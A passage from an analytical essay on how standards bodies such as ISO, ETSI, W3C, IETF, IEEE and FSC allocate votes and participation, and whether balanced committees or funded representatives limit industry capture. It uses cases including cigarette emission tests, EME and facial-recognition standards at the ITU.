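The directive lets the European Commission adapt the measuring methods to scientific developments or international standards. Campaigners now hope it will do so, although National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) warns that such institutional processes can be slow. No member state can change the method alone, because the CJEU sees a single method as a way to keep cigarettes moving freely between countries. The Dutch authorities agree in principle that the test is inadequate, according to TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), an article on the foundation's news site.

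The bigger obstacle is that manufacturers have designed their cigarettes around the existing test. If the Commission switched to the intense method and kept the present limits, no filter cigarette in RIVM's study would remain legal. If it also raised the tar limit to 30 mg to match the new readings, nearly all of them would pass, but the EU would appear to have tripled the amount of tar it permits. Changing the method therefore requires a political choice about how strict the law should be. TabakNee's *EC ordered to tackle rigged cigarette at EU Court hearing* reported that one lawyer at the 2025 CJEU hearing agreed that the method should change but argued that limits based on health alone would have to be zero.

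That choice may come up when the EU revises the directive. Several cities want the revised law to ban filters, mainly because of litter. BAT objects that filters reduce exposure to some toxic substances and make it possible to meet the EU's emission limits, according to UNN's *European cities call on the EU to completely ban cigarette filters*. The second claim is true only if emissions are measured with the filter's ventilation holes open.

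## Who may sit and vote in a standards body

The ISO tobacco committee let company scientists attend and speak, but only countries could vote. ETSI lets companies vote, and the IETF takes no formal votes. These rules affect how a company can win an argument and what an outsider with a good objection can do to stop it.

### What "multi-stakeholder" means

People who defend a standards body often call it "multi-stakeholder", especially in internet governance, without saying what they mean. Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, give the term a definition. In their account, a multi-stakeholder body has:

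- at least two classes of actor, out of states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society;
- a shared task of governance, on issues that the participants regard as public;
- authority that several participants hold, under agreed rules of procedure.

The last condition rules out a body in which one class commands and the others obey. Participants may hold similar formal powers, as voters do in an election, or different ones, as a parliament and a court do. The four classes can combine in 11 ways, and each combination can share authority equally or unequally, so the scheme has 22 types.

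Multi-stakeholder bodies differ from three arrangements that people confuse with them. In an intergovernmental body, only states decide. An industry consortium consists only of firms. In an open consultation, anyone may send comments, but the organiser alone decides what to do with them.

Based on the rules in 2015, Raymond and DeNardis classed the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the standards for web pages, as multi-stakeholder bodies in which participants have roughly equal powers. They excluded the ITU because it reserves its most important decisions for states. They tentatively included ISO and IEC as bodies of states and firms, since some national bodies are government agencies and others are non-profit organisations close to manufacturers. That classification seems generous, because no firm has a vote in ISO, and it overlooks the consumer groups and universities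 on some mirror committees.

The definition sets no limit on how many seats one class may fill, so a committee of 29 company engineers and one consumer advocate could satisfy it. The Global Commission on Internet Governance has a stricter definition, quoted in Global Partners Digital's *New study published on multistakeholder governance*. Under it, affected people can take part if they want to, but "no single interest can unilaterally capture control". Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, considers a yes-or-no label too crude because organisers have applied it to processes that are not particularly open.

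Raymond and DeNardis warn that established companies may use the label "multistakeholder" to keep newcomers out, and that governments may use it to gain powers they never had. They give the example of a United Nations working group that wrote a well-known definition of internet governance in 2005. The definition included roles for governments, companies and civil society, but most of the group's 40 members were senior officials, and none represented the leading internet standards bodies.

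### Why an open body can have an industry majority

Anyone may join an IETF mailing list or attend a meeting, and participants speak for themselves rather than for an employer. Most do have an employer, often a large technology company whose products depend on the standards. Raymond and DeNardis report that fewer participants come from universities and campaign groups. Newcomers need technical knowledge, good English, money for travel and some familiarity with the IETF's customs, and many people who lack these will stay away even though no rule excludes them.

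Suppose 40 companies and 40 consumer groups are equally free to join a committee, and following its work costs each of them €15,000 a year in staff time. For a company that sells the product the standard covers, this is a routine expense. For a charity with five employees, it may mean giving up a campaign. If 30 companies and two charities join, 94% of the participants come from industry, although the committee turned nobody away.

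Simcoe's count of IETF email domains and the Swiss inventory that Graz cites both suggest heavy business participation, but neither shows who wrote the drafts.

The IETF fills its senior posts through a nominating committee. It draws the committee's ten voting members by lot from volunteers who regularly attend meetings, and no more than two of the ten may have the same employer. These rules make it hard for one company to control appointments, though candidates still need an employer who will pay for their time.

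### The main models compared

The table sets out the five main models, together with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which has features of several.

| Body | Who belongs | Who drafts | Who decides | Cost of taking part | What it publishes | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, IEC, CEN-CENELEC | One national body per country (CEN and CENELEC: European countries) | Experts from the national bodies | National bodies, by vote | Varies by country, plus travel and staff time | Sells most standards | National bodies |
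| ITU | States, with companies and others as paying "sector members" or associates | Study groups that include both | States have the final say on treaties and many standards | Annual fee for sector members and associates | Most standards free | In practice, a state has to take up the case |
| ETSI | Companies, public authorities, associations and universities | Members' experts | Members by weighted vote, or national bodies for European Standards | €2,100 a year for a not-for-profit user association, €162,450 for the largest companies | Standards free | Any member |
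| W3C | Organisations | Members' representatives and invited experts | Consensus, then a review by members | Annual fee that depends on size and country | Standards and most drafts free | Anyone can object, and members can call for a vote |
| IETF | No formal membership | Individual volunteers | Chairs judge rough consensus, then a steering group approves | Mailing lists free, with fees and travel for meetings | Standards, meeting records and most mailing lists free | Any participant |
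| IEEE | Individuals or organisations, depending on the project | Working groups | Ballot, with 75% approval | Membership or ballot fees | Sells most standards | Participants |

In an invented dispute over baby monitors that send sound over the internet, the standard must set how quickly a monitor warns parents when it loses its connection. Ten large companies support a limit of 60 seconds, but a consumer group has tests suggesting that 15 seconds would be safer. In this example, each body has agreed to write the standard.

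### National delegations and states

In ISO or IEC, the consumer group starts with the mirror committee in its own country. If it gets a seat there, it can present its tests and ask the national body to oppose the 60-second limit. An international consumer federation with liaison status may also be able to send an expert to the working group, but the federation cannot vote.

The group's objection can delay the draft if a national body takes it up and the committee's leadership treats it as sustained opposition. If 28 countries vote at the enquiry stage, eight must vote against the draft to block it, so the group needs allies on eight mirror committees. The ten companies may already have staff on all of them. If the draft passes, only a national body can appeal, so the group has to persuade one to do it.

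CEN and CENELEC also work through national bodies, but CEN's rules provide for weighted voting, so it matters which countries a group wins over as well as how many. CEN also has an appeal procedure.

In the ITU, neither the companies nor the consumer group can cast a state's vote. Companies that pay to become sector members can still join the study groups, see the ITU's research and help write the text. According to Raymond and DeNardis, governments often consult sector members and may put them on national delegations. Governments may also consult the consumer group, but nothing obliges them to.

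It is less clear whether the group could join the ITU itself, because Raymond and DeNardis say at one point that non-governmental organisations can pay to become members and at another that membership is closed to them. The group's best chance is therefore to persuade a telecommunications ministry, which can raise the objection in the study group, hold up agreement there and oppose approval when the text needs the consent of states. If the ministry prefers the companies' argument, the group cannot vote or appeal on its own.

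### Weighted votes at ETSI

Organisations can join ETSI directly, as full members if they are established in its European area and as associate members otherwise. Both can work in the technical groups. Under the current rules, in force from 1 September (ETSI, 2026), members are to seek consensus first, which ETSI defines in almost the same words as ISO. If they can't reach it, they vote, and a proposal needs at least 71% of the weighted votes cast.

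A company's voting weight depends on its worldwide turnover from electronic communications and related products. A company with more than €8 billion of this turnover has 29 votes. Small firms, universities and not-for-profit user associations have three each. Ten companies in the top class would have 290 votes between them.

Suppose *n* user associations vote against the 60-second limit and nobody else takes part. They block it if

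290 / (290 + 3*n*) < 0.71

which requires at least 40 associations. With 39, the companies have 71.3% of the votes and win. With 40, they have 70.7% and lose.

The weights give large companies more votes than associations, but not in proportion to their fees. At the rates in ETSI's *Contribution classes*, the ten companies pay €1,624,500 a year together, or about €5,600 a vote. The 40 associations pay €84,000, or €700 a vote. If votes were proportional to fees, each large company would have 77 times as many votes as an association, but it has fewer than ten times as many. The consumer group's difficulty is finding 39 separate associations that care about baby monitors and can spare someone to follow the work. Observer status would be a worse choice for the group than membership, because it cost €4,200 in 2025, twice the fee for a voting association, and ETSI gave observers no access to technical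 work.

ETSI counts only one vote from each group of companies under common control, so Halden, the invented smoke-alarm maker with affiliates in seven countries, could not vote seven times. It could still enrol all seven, at €6,300 for each additional member, and send seven engineers to a technical group, because the rule does not limit how many of a company's employees join the discussion.

Companies vote on "ETSI Standards", but national standards bodies vote on "European Standards", including those that the Commission requests. Each country's vote is weighted, from 29 for France or Germany to 7 for Denmark and less for some others. If the baby-monitor limit were part of a harmonised standard, the ten companies could write most of the draft but would then need the support of national bodies. The Annex III organisation for consumers could not vote, but it could comment, and ETSI would have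 to give its comments "due consideration".

Any member can appeal a decision, or the way a group reached it, to ETSI's Board and then to its General Assembly, where votes are also weighted. A member must exhaust these appeals before suing. If it loses in court, it must reimburse ETSI's reasonable costs, including lawyers' fees and staff time, even if it resigns. The rule discourages frivolous claims, but a charity that pays €2,100 a year may find the risk much harder to bear than a company that pays €162,450.

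### Equal members and a Council at W3C

According to W3C's *Process Document* (2023), its members are also organisations, but each has one representative on the Advisory Committee, which oversees the consortium's work. The consumer group would have the same weight there as any one of the companies, so they would outnumber it ten to one, compared with almost 97 to one in ETSI's weighted votes.

The group doesn't have to join in order to object. W3C describes how an individual can challenge a working group's decision by registering a Formal Objection:

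1. The staff, known as the Team, try to find a solution that the objector accepts.
2. If they fail, they write a report for the W3C Council.
3. The Council either upholds the objection or overrules it.

Tim Berners-Lee, W3C's founder and Director, used to decide objections. An early paper on a "director-free" W3C called for a replacement that would inspire the same confidence in its depth of analysis and lack of bias. According to W3C (2023), the consortium did not leave the decision to its staff because they might put its sources of funding ahead of "doing the right thing", and it rejected a direct vote of members because that would have turned every objection into a political campaign. Objections instead go to a Council made up of the chief executive and two bodies elected by the members, one for procedure and one for technical questions. The Council had 21 people in W3C's 2023 account.

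The Council prevents companies from immediately outvoting the consumer group, but their numbers still give them some influence because member organisations elect most of the Council. W3C lists one objection that the Council upheld, about declaring a phone vibration standard obsolete, and another that it overruled, about citing an ISO/IEC document in a digital credentials specification. Members can also lose when they object to a text meant to protect users. In May 2025 the Council overruled an objection to W3C's *Privacy Principles* that had raised concerns about competition and had been open since at least 2024 (Le Hégaret, 2025).

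So the consumer group can speak, delay the 60-second limit by months and, if it convinces the Council, block it. If the Council overrules the group, a member's representative can ask for an appeal to the whole Advisory Committee, which turns the dispute into the kind of campaign that W3C wanted to avoid.

### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF summarises its method as "rough consensus and running code". A working group discusses a draft on its mailing list, and the chair decides whether the group broadly agrees. At meetings, the chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge support without an exact count.

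RFC 7282, the IETF's 2014 guidance on consensus, tells chairs to consider the objections rather than how many people are on each side. A group can reach rough consensus when it has properly considered every issue, even if it has not satisfied everyone who raised one. A hundred people in favor and five against might not be rough consensus if the five have found a serious flaw that nobody has answered. A group might also have rough consensus with only five people in favor, for example when the hundred opponents offer no new argument. Under this guidance, Allied Tube would have gained little by recruiting 155 people.

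This gives the consumer group its best chance of having its argument judged on the merits. It can join the list for free and post its test results. If the ten companies reply only that they prefer 60 seconds, the chair should not declare consensus. The group can delay the draft until someone answers its objection.

The companies might reply that a 15-second limit produces many more false alarms, and that tired parents would switch the warning off. That is a real answer, even if the group disagrees, so the chair may conclude that the working group has considered the issue and move on. Nobody has measured which risk parents would rather accept, and the IETF has no way of asking them. A rule that favors technical arguments works less well when the remaining disagreement is about values.

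If a consumer group thinks the chair of an IETF working group has ignored its evidence, it can appeal to the responsible area director, then to the steering group, and then to the Internet Architecture Board, a senior IETF committee. It doesn't need a sponsor or have to pay a fee. But the people who hear these appeals all come from the same technical community. In Raymond and DeNardis's account, differences in influence at the IETF come mostly from expertise and reputation rather than formal position, and a consumer group new to the field has little of either.

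### The two ballots at IEEE

IEEE runs some projects with individuals as voters and others with organisations as voters. In the first kind, people take part as themselves, as they do in the IETF, but IEEE counts their votes. The second kind is closer to W3C, with one vote for each organisation. In both, at least 75% of the voters must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those who vote for or against must approve.

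The choice between individual and organisational ballots would matter a great deal to the consumer group. If five employees from each of the ten companies voted in an individual ballot, the 60-second limit would have 50 votes in favour, and the group would need 17 votes against to block it. If organisations voted, the limit would have ten votes in favour, and four organisations could block it. IEEE also has rules on the balance of interests among voters, which might prevent such a one-sided individual ballot.

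| Body | Can the group speak for itself? | What would block the 60-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO or IEC | In its national mirror committee, if admitted | 8 of 28 national votes |
| ITU | Only if a state or the ITU lets it in | Opposition from states |
| ETSI, own standard | Yes, as a member | 40 associations against the 10 companies |
| W3C | Yes, even as an outsider | A Council decision, or a successful members' appeal |
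| IETF | Yes, on the mailing list | A serious objection that the working group has not answered |
| IEEE | Yes, as a participant | 17 individuals, or 4 organisations |

### Encrypted Media Extensions

W3C's dispute over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) was one such contest. Film studios require streaming services to encrypt their films. EME gives web pages a standard way to unlock the video through a proprietary decryption module in the browser. The specification's editors worked for Google, Microsoft and Netflix.

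The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights charity, joined W3C in 2013 and opposed the work. American law can make it illegal to break a digital lock even for a legitimate purpose, so a researcher looking for security flaws in a decryption module might face a lawsuit. As a compromise, the EFF proposed that W3C's members promise not to use such laws against researchers and others acting lawfully. The members did not agree on the proposal, and W3C did not make the promise a condition of publishing the standard.

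In July 2017 Berners-Lee overruled the objections and approved EME. He had argued that studios would protect their films in any case, and that a module inside the browser was better for users than the separate plug-ins it replaced. The EFF then collected enough support from other members to force a vote, the first appeal of its kind in W3C's history. The members upheld the decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. W3C published the standard in September, and the EFF resigned the same day.

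W3C did well by the usual tests of openness. A charity joined, argued its case for four years, proposed an amendment and obtained a vote in which it had the same weight as Google or any other large company. But fewer than half of the members voted, and the published totals do not show how many of the 108 were companies with a stake in streaming.

The threshold also mattered. Of the members who voted for or against, 65.5% supported publication and 34.5% opposed it. ISO requires two-thirds support and no more than a quarter opposed, so the result would have fallen just short of the first requirement and been well over the second limit. It would also have missed ETSI's 71% threshold if every vote had counted equally. This comparison is only suggestive, because the W3C ballot was an appeal against a decision already made, and members might have bargained differently if they had needed a larger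 majority.

The EFF could delay W3C's endorsement, but the delay also put little pressure on the companies, because the main browsers already supported EME by 2017. Viewers could watch encrypted films whether or not W3C had finished the standard. The baby-monitor campaigners would face a similar problem if all ten companies had already built 60 seconds into their devices.

It is doubtful that this amounts to capture. The companies clearly had an interest in the text and influenced it. But viewers gained a way to watch films without plug-ins, and people disagree about how much protection W3C owed to researchers. The refusal of the EFF's compromise is the best evidence of the intent that Carpenter and Moss require, although members may have had honest doubts about using a technical standard to limit their legal rights.

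An objection like the EFF's would now go to the Council instead of to one man. The Council might be more sceptical, but appealing has not become easier for members. The current rules, in effect since 18 August 2025 (Jia, 2025, *2025 Process Document operational*), set a higher threshold for appeal votes when turnout is low.

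## Whether balanced committees change the result

W3C gave the EFF the same vote as Google, but it does not limit how many of its members may be companies. Other bodies try to balance the interests represented. A body can cap the share of seats any one interest may hold, or sort its members into chambers and require each chamber to agree. A government can pay for representatives of people who could not otherwise attend. A body can also disclose who employs or funds each participant.

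These remedies act on different premises of the argument that companies have captured a standard.

| Remedy | Premise it addresses | What companies can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on seats | Companies hold most of the seats | Supply the draft and the test data |
| Separate chambers | Those seats give companies influence over the text | Block a stricter text in their own chamber |
| Funded representatives | The same premise, because critics gain time and expertise | Outspend the representatives |
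| Disclosure | Companies hold most of the seats, and their interests diverge from the public's (outsiders can check both) | Carry on as before, in public view |

None of them acts directly on the last premise, that the finished standard falls short of what the public interest required.

### A cap on each interest

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American national standards. ANSI (2025) tells these organisations to consider at least three categories of interest: producers, users and a general-interest group. Under its historical criteria, no category may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on any other committee.

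In the invented home battery case, manufacturers' engineers filled every seat and chose a casing that contained a fire for five minutes. If the committee had twelve seats, a one-third cap would limit the manufacturers to four. Builders and installers might take four as users, and fire officers and academics the other four. ANSI gives two-thirds approval as an example of a voting rule. Under that rule, the manufacturers could not pass a text alone. They could block one alone only if one of the other eight members abstained, because eight votes to four is exactly two-thirds and seven to four is less.

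But builders who buy batteries may want cheap casings as much as the manufacturers do. Together the two groups would have eight votes, enough to pass the five-minute rule over everyone else's objections. The neighbours whose flats might burn neither make nor buy the batteries. ANSI lists "directly affected public" among the additional categories a committee might use, but asks for them only "where appropriate".

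The cap is also less strict than the fractions suggest, because organisers of an unbalanced committee must look for more members but do not have to remove any. In a proposed revision of the rule, ANSI confirmed that organisers must keep evidence of this search to show auditors. The separate ban on dominance by one interest is tested only if an interested party complains in writing.

A cap on industry seats would have changed little in the events behind the two American lawsuits, because one subcommittee chairman alone answered the question about Hydrolevel's device, and the steel companies packed a meeting of members, not the expert panel. On the ISO cigarette committee, where industry apparently held most of the seats, a cap would have changed the membership substantially. CORESTA would still have written the drafts and run the experiments, so the new members would also have needed a laboratory.

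A standards body that balances its technical committees may not apply the same balance when it sets its other rules. Contreras (2019) cites a study which found that many standards bodies use significantly different procedures for technical standards and for their own policies, such as those on patents. A balanced committee can therefore work under a licensing policy that other people adopted through a different procedure.

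### How a large majority can fail in one chamber

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) runs a certification scheme for wood and paper. Its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. According to FSC, each chamber holds a third of the votes, and within each one northern and southern members have equal weight. The members vote on motions, for instance to change the bylaws, start a new policy or overturn a board decision.

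The rules for the 2025 General Assembly, in FSC (2025), set three conditions for a motion to pass:

- members with more than half of the voting power in each chamber take part;
- a simple majority in each chamber votes in favour;
- two-thirds of all the votes are in favour.

Abstentions count towards the first condition but not the other two. A motion that meets all three has consensus, which the FSC defines as the absence of sustained opposition.

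Suppose everyone votes on a motion that timber companies and environmental groups like and most trade unions and community groups oppose.

| Chamber | In favour within the chamber | Contribution to the overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 98% | 32.7% |
| Environmental | 90% | 30.0% |
| Social | 48% | 16.0% |
| All members | | 78.7% |

The motion has far more than two-thirds of the votes but fails because it lacks a majority in the social chamber. Support could reach 83.3% and the motion would still fail if the other two chambers backed it unanimously and the social chamber split evenly. That split could occur if all the chamber's northern members voted one way and all its southern members the other. Either group could then block the motion with a sixth of all the votes. If those opposing votes were spread evenly across the three chambers, the motion would pass easily.

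This arrangement makes recruitment much less useful. Allied Tube's 155 recruits could have swung the economic chamber, but they could not have raised its weight above a third. To gain more influence, they would have had to pass as environmental or social members. The proxy rules are a weakness, since one member may vote for five organisations and any number of individuals.

Chambers also affect how people negotiate. In 2025 each chamber could pick only one motion for amendment during the assembly, and the new wording needed signatures from at least ten members of every chamber, so a company that wanted to change a text had to persuade some unions and environmental groups before the vote.

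But companies have the same veto, so half of the economic chamber can stop a stricter rule that every environmental and social member supports. The value of a veto also depends on what happens without an agreement. In the battery example, the five-minute rule saves neighbours €60 in fire damage per battery compared with no standard. If a residents' chamber rejects the rule and the manufacturers leave the talks, the residents lose that €60. The residents' threat to reject the rule works only if the manufacturers need a standard, perhaps because a law gives them a presumption of conformity for following it.

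### Six groups and one national vote

ISO tried another form of balance for ISO 26000, its standard on social responsibility. The subject covers labour practices, the environment, consumer issues and fair trading, so a committee of company specialists would have had an obvious problem of authority. In ISO's usual method, national delegations each present an agreed position. For this project, as ISO (2005) reported from the first meeting, a country could instead nominate up to six experts, one from each of these categories:

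1. industry
2. government
3. labour
4. consumers
5. non-governmental organisations
6. service, support, research and others, a mixed group that included academics and consultants

International organisations could send experts too. The national bodies of Brazil and Sweden led the work together. Jorge Cajazeira, Brazil's nominee, chaired the group, and Sweden supplied the vice-chair. Quality Digest reported that ISO had paired a developing country with an industrial one to encourage other developing countries to take part.

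ISO's Secretary-General counted 99 countries in the ISO 26000 working group, about 69 of them developing ones (ISO, 2010). ISO's *The rise of being “social”* reports 450 experts, 40 international organisations, eight meetings over five years and more than 25,000 written comments. According to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *ISO 26000 for CSR approved for publication*, the group was also balanced by region and gender.

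Some delegations were incomplete. ISO (2008) reported that 386 experts from 76 countries and 33 other organisations attended a 2008 meeting. Full delegations of six from 76 countries would have brought 456 people, so at least 70 places were empty. Industry had more than its one seat in six because the International Chamber of Commerce and the International Organization of Employers could also nominate experts.

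The committee balanced stakeholder groups only during the drafting of ISO 26000. *Is ISO 26000 ready for revision* explains that ISO kept its existing rules for the final ballot, which gave each country one vote and gave none to stakeholder groups or international organisations. Even if labour experts from every country had opposed the text, they could have affected the ballot only by persuading their national bodies. The national bodies approved the standard in 2010.

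ISO 26000 offers guidance and sets no requirements, so auditors cannot certify companies against it as they can against ISO 9001. ISO was already calling the document a "future guideline" when the group first met in March 2005. The lack of requirements makes ISO 26000 a weaker test of whether balanced committees change the result. A company that disliked a paragraph could ignore it without losing a certificate or a market, so it had less reason to fight over the wording than it would with a harmonised standard.

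The participation figures also do not show which groups changed the text. In one early change, ISO dropped the word "corporate" from a planned standard on corporate social responsibility after its members asked why it should cover only companies. The wider scope included charities and ministries and drew some attention away from business, though ISO attributes the idea to its members in general, not to industry. To measure each group's influence on the rest of the text, a researcher would have to sort the 25,000 comments by stakeholder group and compare how many the drafters accepted from each. The researcher would also have to separate substantive changes from wording corrections, since a group could get hundreds of small edits accepted but lose on the one clause it cared about.

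### The EU's paid representatives

The EU pays four organisations to follow standards work on behalf of people who have little money or time for it. They are called the Annex III organisations, after the annex of *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) that sets the funding conditions. The organisation for small firms, for example, must be non-governmental and non-profit, and have a mandate from small-business associations in at least two-thirds of the member states.

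The European Commission gave their average annual EU funding in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who was looking into standards for AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU funding a year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 |

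SBS receives grants for particular activities, and the other three receive operating grants. The grants total about €4.2 million and cover work on all subjects. Ten companies in ETSI's top class together pay €1.62 million a year in membership fees alone, more than ANEC's whole grant.

Under the EU's system, the European standards bodies must facilitate appropriate representation of small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups, and report on it to the Commission every year. The Annex III organisations can send experts to technical committees and working groups, comment on drafts and lead a group. The Commission also consults them before it requests a standard. But only national bodies can vote on European standards. If ANEC's expert loses an argument in the working group, ANEC must persuade enough national bodies to oppose the draft. To do that, it needs support in the national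 mirror committees, where consumer groups are often missing.

The arrangement has probably made a difference. SBS (2024) said the regulation had significantly improved inclusiveness and helped secure funding for the Annex III organisations, though SBS is one of them. It also said that small firms' interests were often still underrepresented, and SBS (2025) called for further improvements. ETUC, which represents trade unions, is more critical, arguing that industry still predominates in the system and that formal representation is not enough by itself.

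The European Commission largely agrees with them. Its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) rates the regulation as "moderately effective" at increasing the participation of small firms and civil society, but reports that many consider these groups' real impact limited. They often lack the staff, money and skills for long technical projects at national, European and international level. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission also listed as obstacles the way standards bodies govern themselves and patchy participation in national committees, which the organisations think reduces their impact in Europe.

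These findings rest largely on consultations and interviews. They show that experienced participants doubt their own influence, which is worth taking seriously, but they do not trace how particular clauses were decided.

More money would address only some of these obstacles. ECOS's *Complementary responses to the Public Consultation on the Revision of the regulation* (2025) asks for alternatives to traditional voting, to offset civil society's limited representation. One option is to give the four organisations a joint power to send a draft back once, with reasons. This would be much weaker than an FSC chamber's veto, but the committee would have to answer the objection before national bodies voted.

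### Disclosing affiliations

Under ANSI's rules, an interested party can ask for the name, affiliation and interest category of each committee member. Members who take part as individuals must also name any sponsor that pays for their participation. The organisers need to know about any outside funding because it may change a member's category. The consultant whom Halden secretly paid to join a committee on smoke alarms would have to reveal the payments and would probably count as a producer.

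By contrast, according to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC tell participants in their code of conduct not to identify other participants or their employers without consent when using information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes. Outsiders therefore cannot count the seats that companies hold, which a critic or defender of the committee would want to do first.

A standards body could publish a list of members and their funders without attributing remarks to anyone, and still keep the discussion private. Privacy has a legitimate purpose, because engineers may speak more frankly and concede more if their employers' customers will not read about it.

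Still, disclosing affiliations would not have exposed the worst conduct in the Hydrolevel case. ASME knew where its subcommittee's officers worked, but not that the chairman had helped write the question he was answering. Finding hidden authors requires a record of who drafted and changed each clause, because a register of employers reveals only hidden clients. Disclosure may also change nothing, as with the tobacco committee's chairman, whose work on ventilated filters was known.

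### Objections to balance

Balanced committees take longer to reach agreement, because every additional group can raise objections and a group with a veto can hold out for concessions. ISO 26000 took five years, longer than ISO and IEC now normally allow a project before the approval stage, even with an extension.

But ordinary European standards are no faster. According to the Commission's 2025 evaluation, a harmonised standard takes six years on average, and only three of those are spent drafting and building consensus. The evaluation lists procedural hurdles, poor drafts, bad coordination and too few digital tools among the main causes of delay, but not the presence of consumers or unions. Simcoe's figures from the IETF likewise show that companies with competing designs can delay one another even when no charities are involved.

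The EU may soon test whether it can set standards faster while broadening participation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed a new regulation in October 2026 to replace the current one. The proposal aims to cut the average standard-setting time from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, it would also strengthen the duty of standards bodies to include small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) adds that national bodies would have to lower the cost of taking part for small firms. The small-business association SMEUnited warns, in a statement published in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposal could narrow small firms' role to supporting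 EU legislation. Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed to any of the proposal.

A more troubling objection is that balance can lend authority to a weak text. A company that follows ISO 26000 loosely can point out that unions, consumers and charities from around the world helped to write it. Critics on the committee may have won little, but their participation makes the standard harder for outsiders to attack. They can reply that the text would exist without them and might be worse, and that they can walk out, as the EFF did. The lack of certification also offers some protection, because a company cannot buy an ISO 26000 certificate to display. Still, a group should be able to publish its dissent alongside the standard, so that readers can tell whether it agreed with the text or only took part.

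Balance can also depend on who chooses the representatives and defines the categories. ISO's national bodies nominated many of the people who spoke for labour and consumers on ISO 26000, and a national body could pick a milder union over one it found troublesome. Under ANSI's rules, the organisers define the interest categories but may not create one to avoid the balance requirement. FSC members apply to a chamber themselves, but somebody has to decide whether a consultant who works for timber firms belongs in the environmental chamber. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists motions on criteria for assigning new members and on a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples. If all four chambers had equal weight, each existing chamber's share of the votes would fall from a third to a quarter.

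The EU sets the tests in law, where a committee cannot adjust them, and requires a mandate from national associations. This is a better safeguard against industry choosing its own critics than nomination by a committee, but it makes the representatives depend on the EU. ANEC (2025) says it has no alternative to EU money and so must accept the growing administrative burden that comes with it. The European Commission states that its partnership agreements do not oblige it to award the annual operating grants. A representative in that position may hesitate to criticise the Commission, even if willing to criticise the companies.

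The people affected can also give a mandate only if they have organised. Consumers, workers and small firms have national associations that can do this, but the neighbours of people who own home batteries have none, so nobody could meet the test on their behalf.

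## Governments acting through companies and delegations

China pays companies to follow standards work, as the EU does for charities and trade unions. *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) reports that China has subsidised membership fees, travel and training, and given cash awards to participants who submit proposals or win leadership posts. A Chinese engineer in a working group may therefore be serving their employer, the government or both.

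### When a company and its government want the same text

Suppose Halden, the invented smoke-alarm maker, and its home government both want the open-flame test. Halden may have written the test to protect its sales and then persuaded officials to back it, which could lead to capture by a company. Officials may instead have told Halden to propose the test because it serves their own policy, in which case the state is directing the company. Or the government may send a delegate to argue and vote for the test in the country's name. ISO and the ITU exist for countries to present their positions, so voting openly this way is not an abuse, although the result can still harm people.

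Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent by the industry, so it does not fit a company that is only following government orders. The remedies also differ, because a cap on company seats would limit Halden but do little about a ministry that can also instruct the national body.

The fact that Halden and its government agree does not settle which of these is happening. The best evidence comes from points where their interests diverge:

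- Dated drafts can show who had the idea first.
- If Halden supports a clause that costs it sales but serves a government policy, it may be acting on instructions. The same is true if its rivals at home support a test that only Halden's alarms can pass.
- If foreign manufacturers with no ties to that government want the same test, a commercial motive becomes more likely.
- A grant that pays for travel leaves Halden free to choose its position, while a grant that depends on how it votes does not.

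Subsidies for attendance are therefore weak evidence that a government directs the participants, and China is not alone in favouring such subsidies. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), a report from the United States Studies Centre in Australia, notes that an American government plan of July 2024 also called for incentives to take part.

Some reports say that Chinese participants vote as a bloc. Mueller and Yoo say that nobody fully knows how these participants coordinate, though most observers assume some direction from the party-state. They also cite a Carnegie Endowment study in which other participants generally regarded manipulative tactics as the exception. Companies can also influence the state. The Digital Silk Road, China's programme of telecommunications projects abroad, began with technology companies looking for new markets, and the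 government adopted it later.

### Facial recognition at the ITU

In late 2019 the Financial Times reported, citing leaked documents, that Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. The companies included the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom. The standards would allow different companies' surveillance systems to work together, according to Axios's *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019).

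The usual argument for such a standard is interoperability, since a city that bought cameras from one company could buy software from another. The companies also had a commercial motive. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* points out that developing countries are more likely than others to adopt ITU standards as policy. A supplier that helped write the standard would probably have compliant products ready to sell them.

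Human-rights campaigners called the proposals a threat to civil liberties, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019). Axios links the facial recognition industry's growth to Chinese state funding and purchases for surveillance of Uighurs, more than a million of whom China had sent to camps.

This history shows that the Chinese government had an interest in the industry, and its ownership of China Telecom gave it a way to issue instructions. But companies that sell surveillance systems would want such standards without being told to. The reports describe no instruction, and no clause that served the state but harmed the companies, so the evidence that the state directed them is weak. The companies were also still seeking approval for the proposals described, so the reports are evidence only of an attempt to set the rules.

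The danger to the public does not depend on whether the companies were acting on government orders. States have the final say on many ITU standards, which normally lets them check companies, but in this case some of those states were also potential customers, and the people the cameras would film were not represented.

### Huawei's New IP

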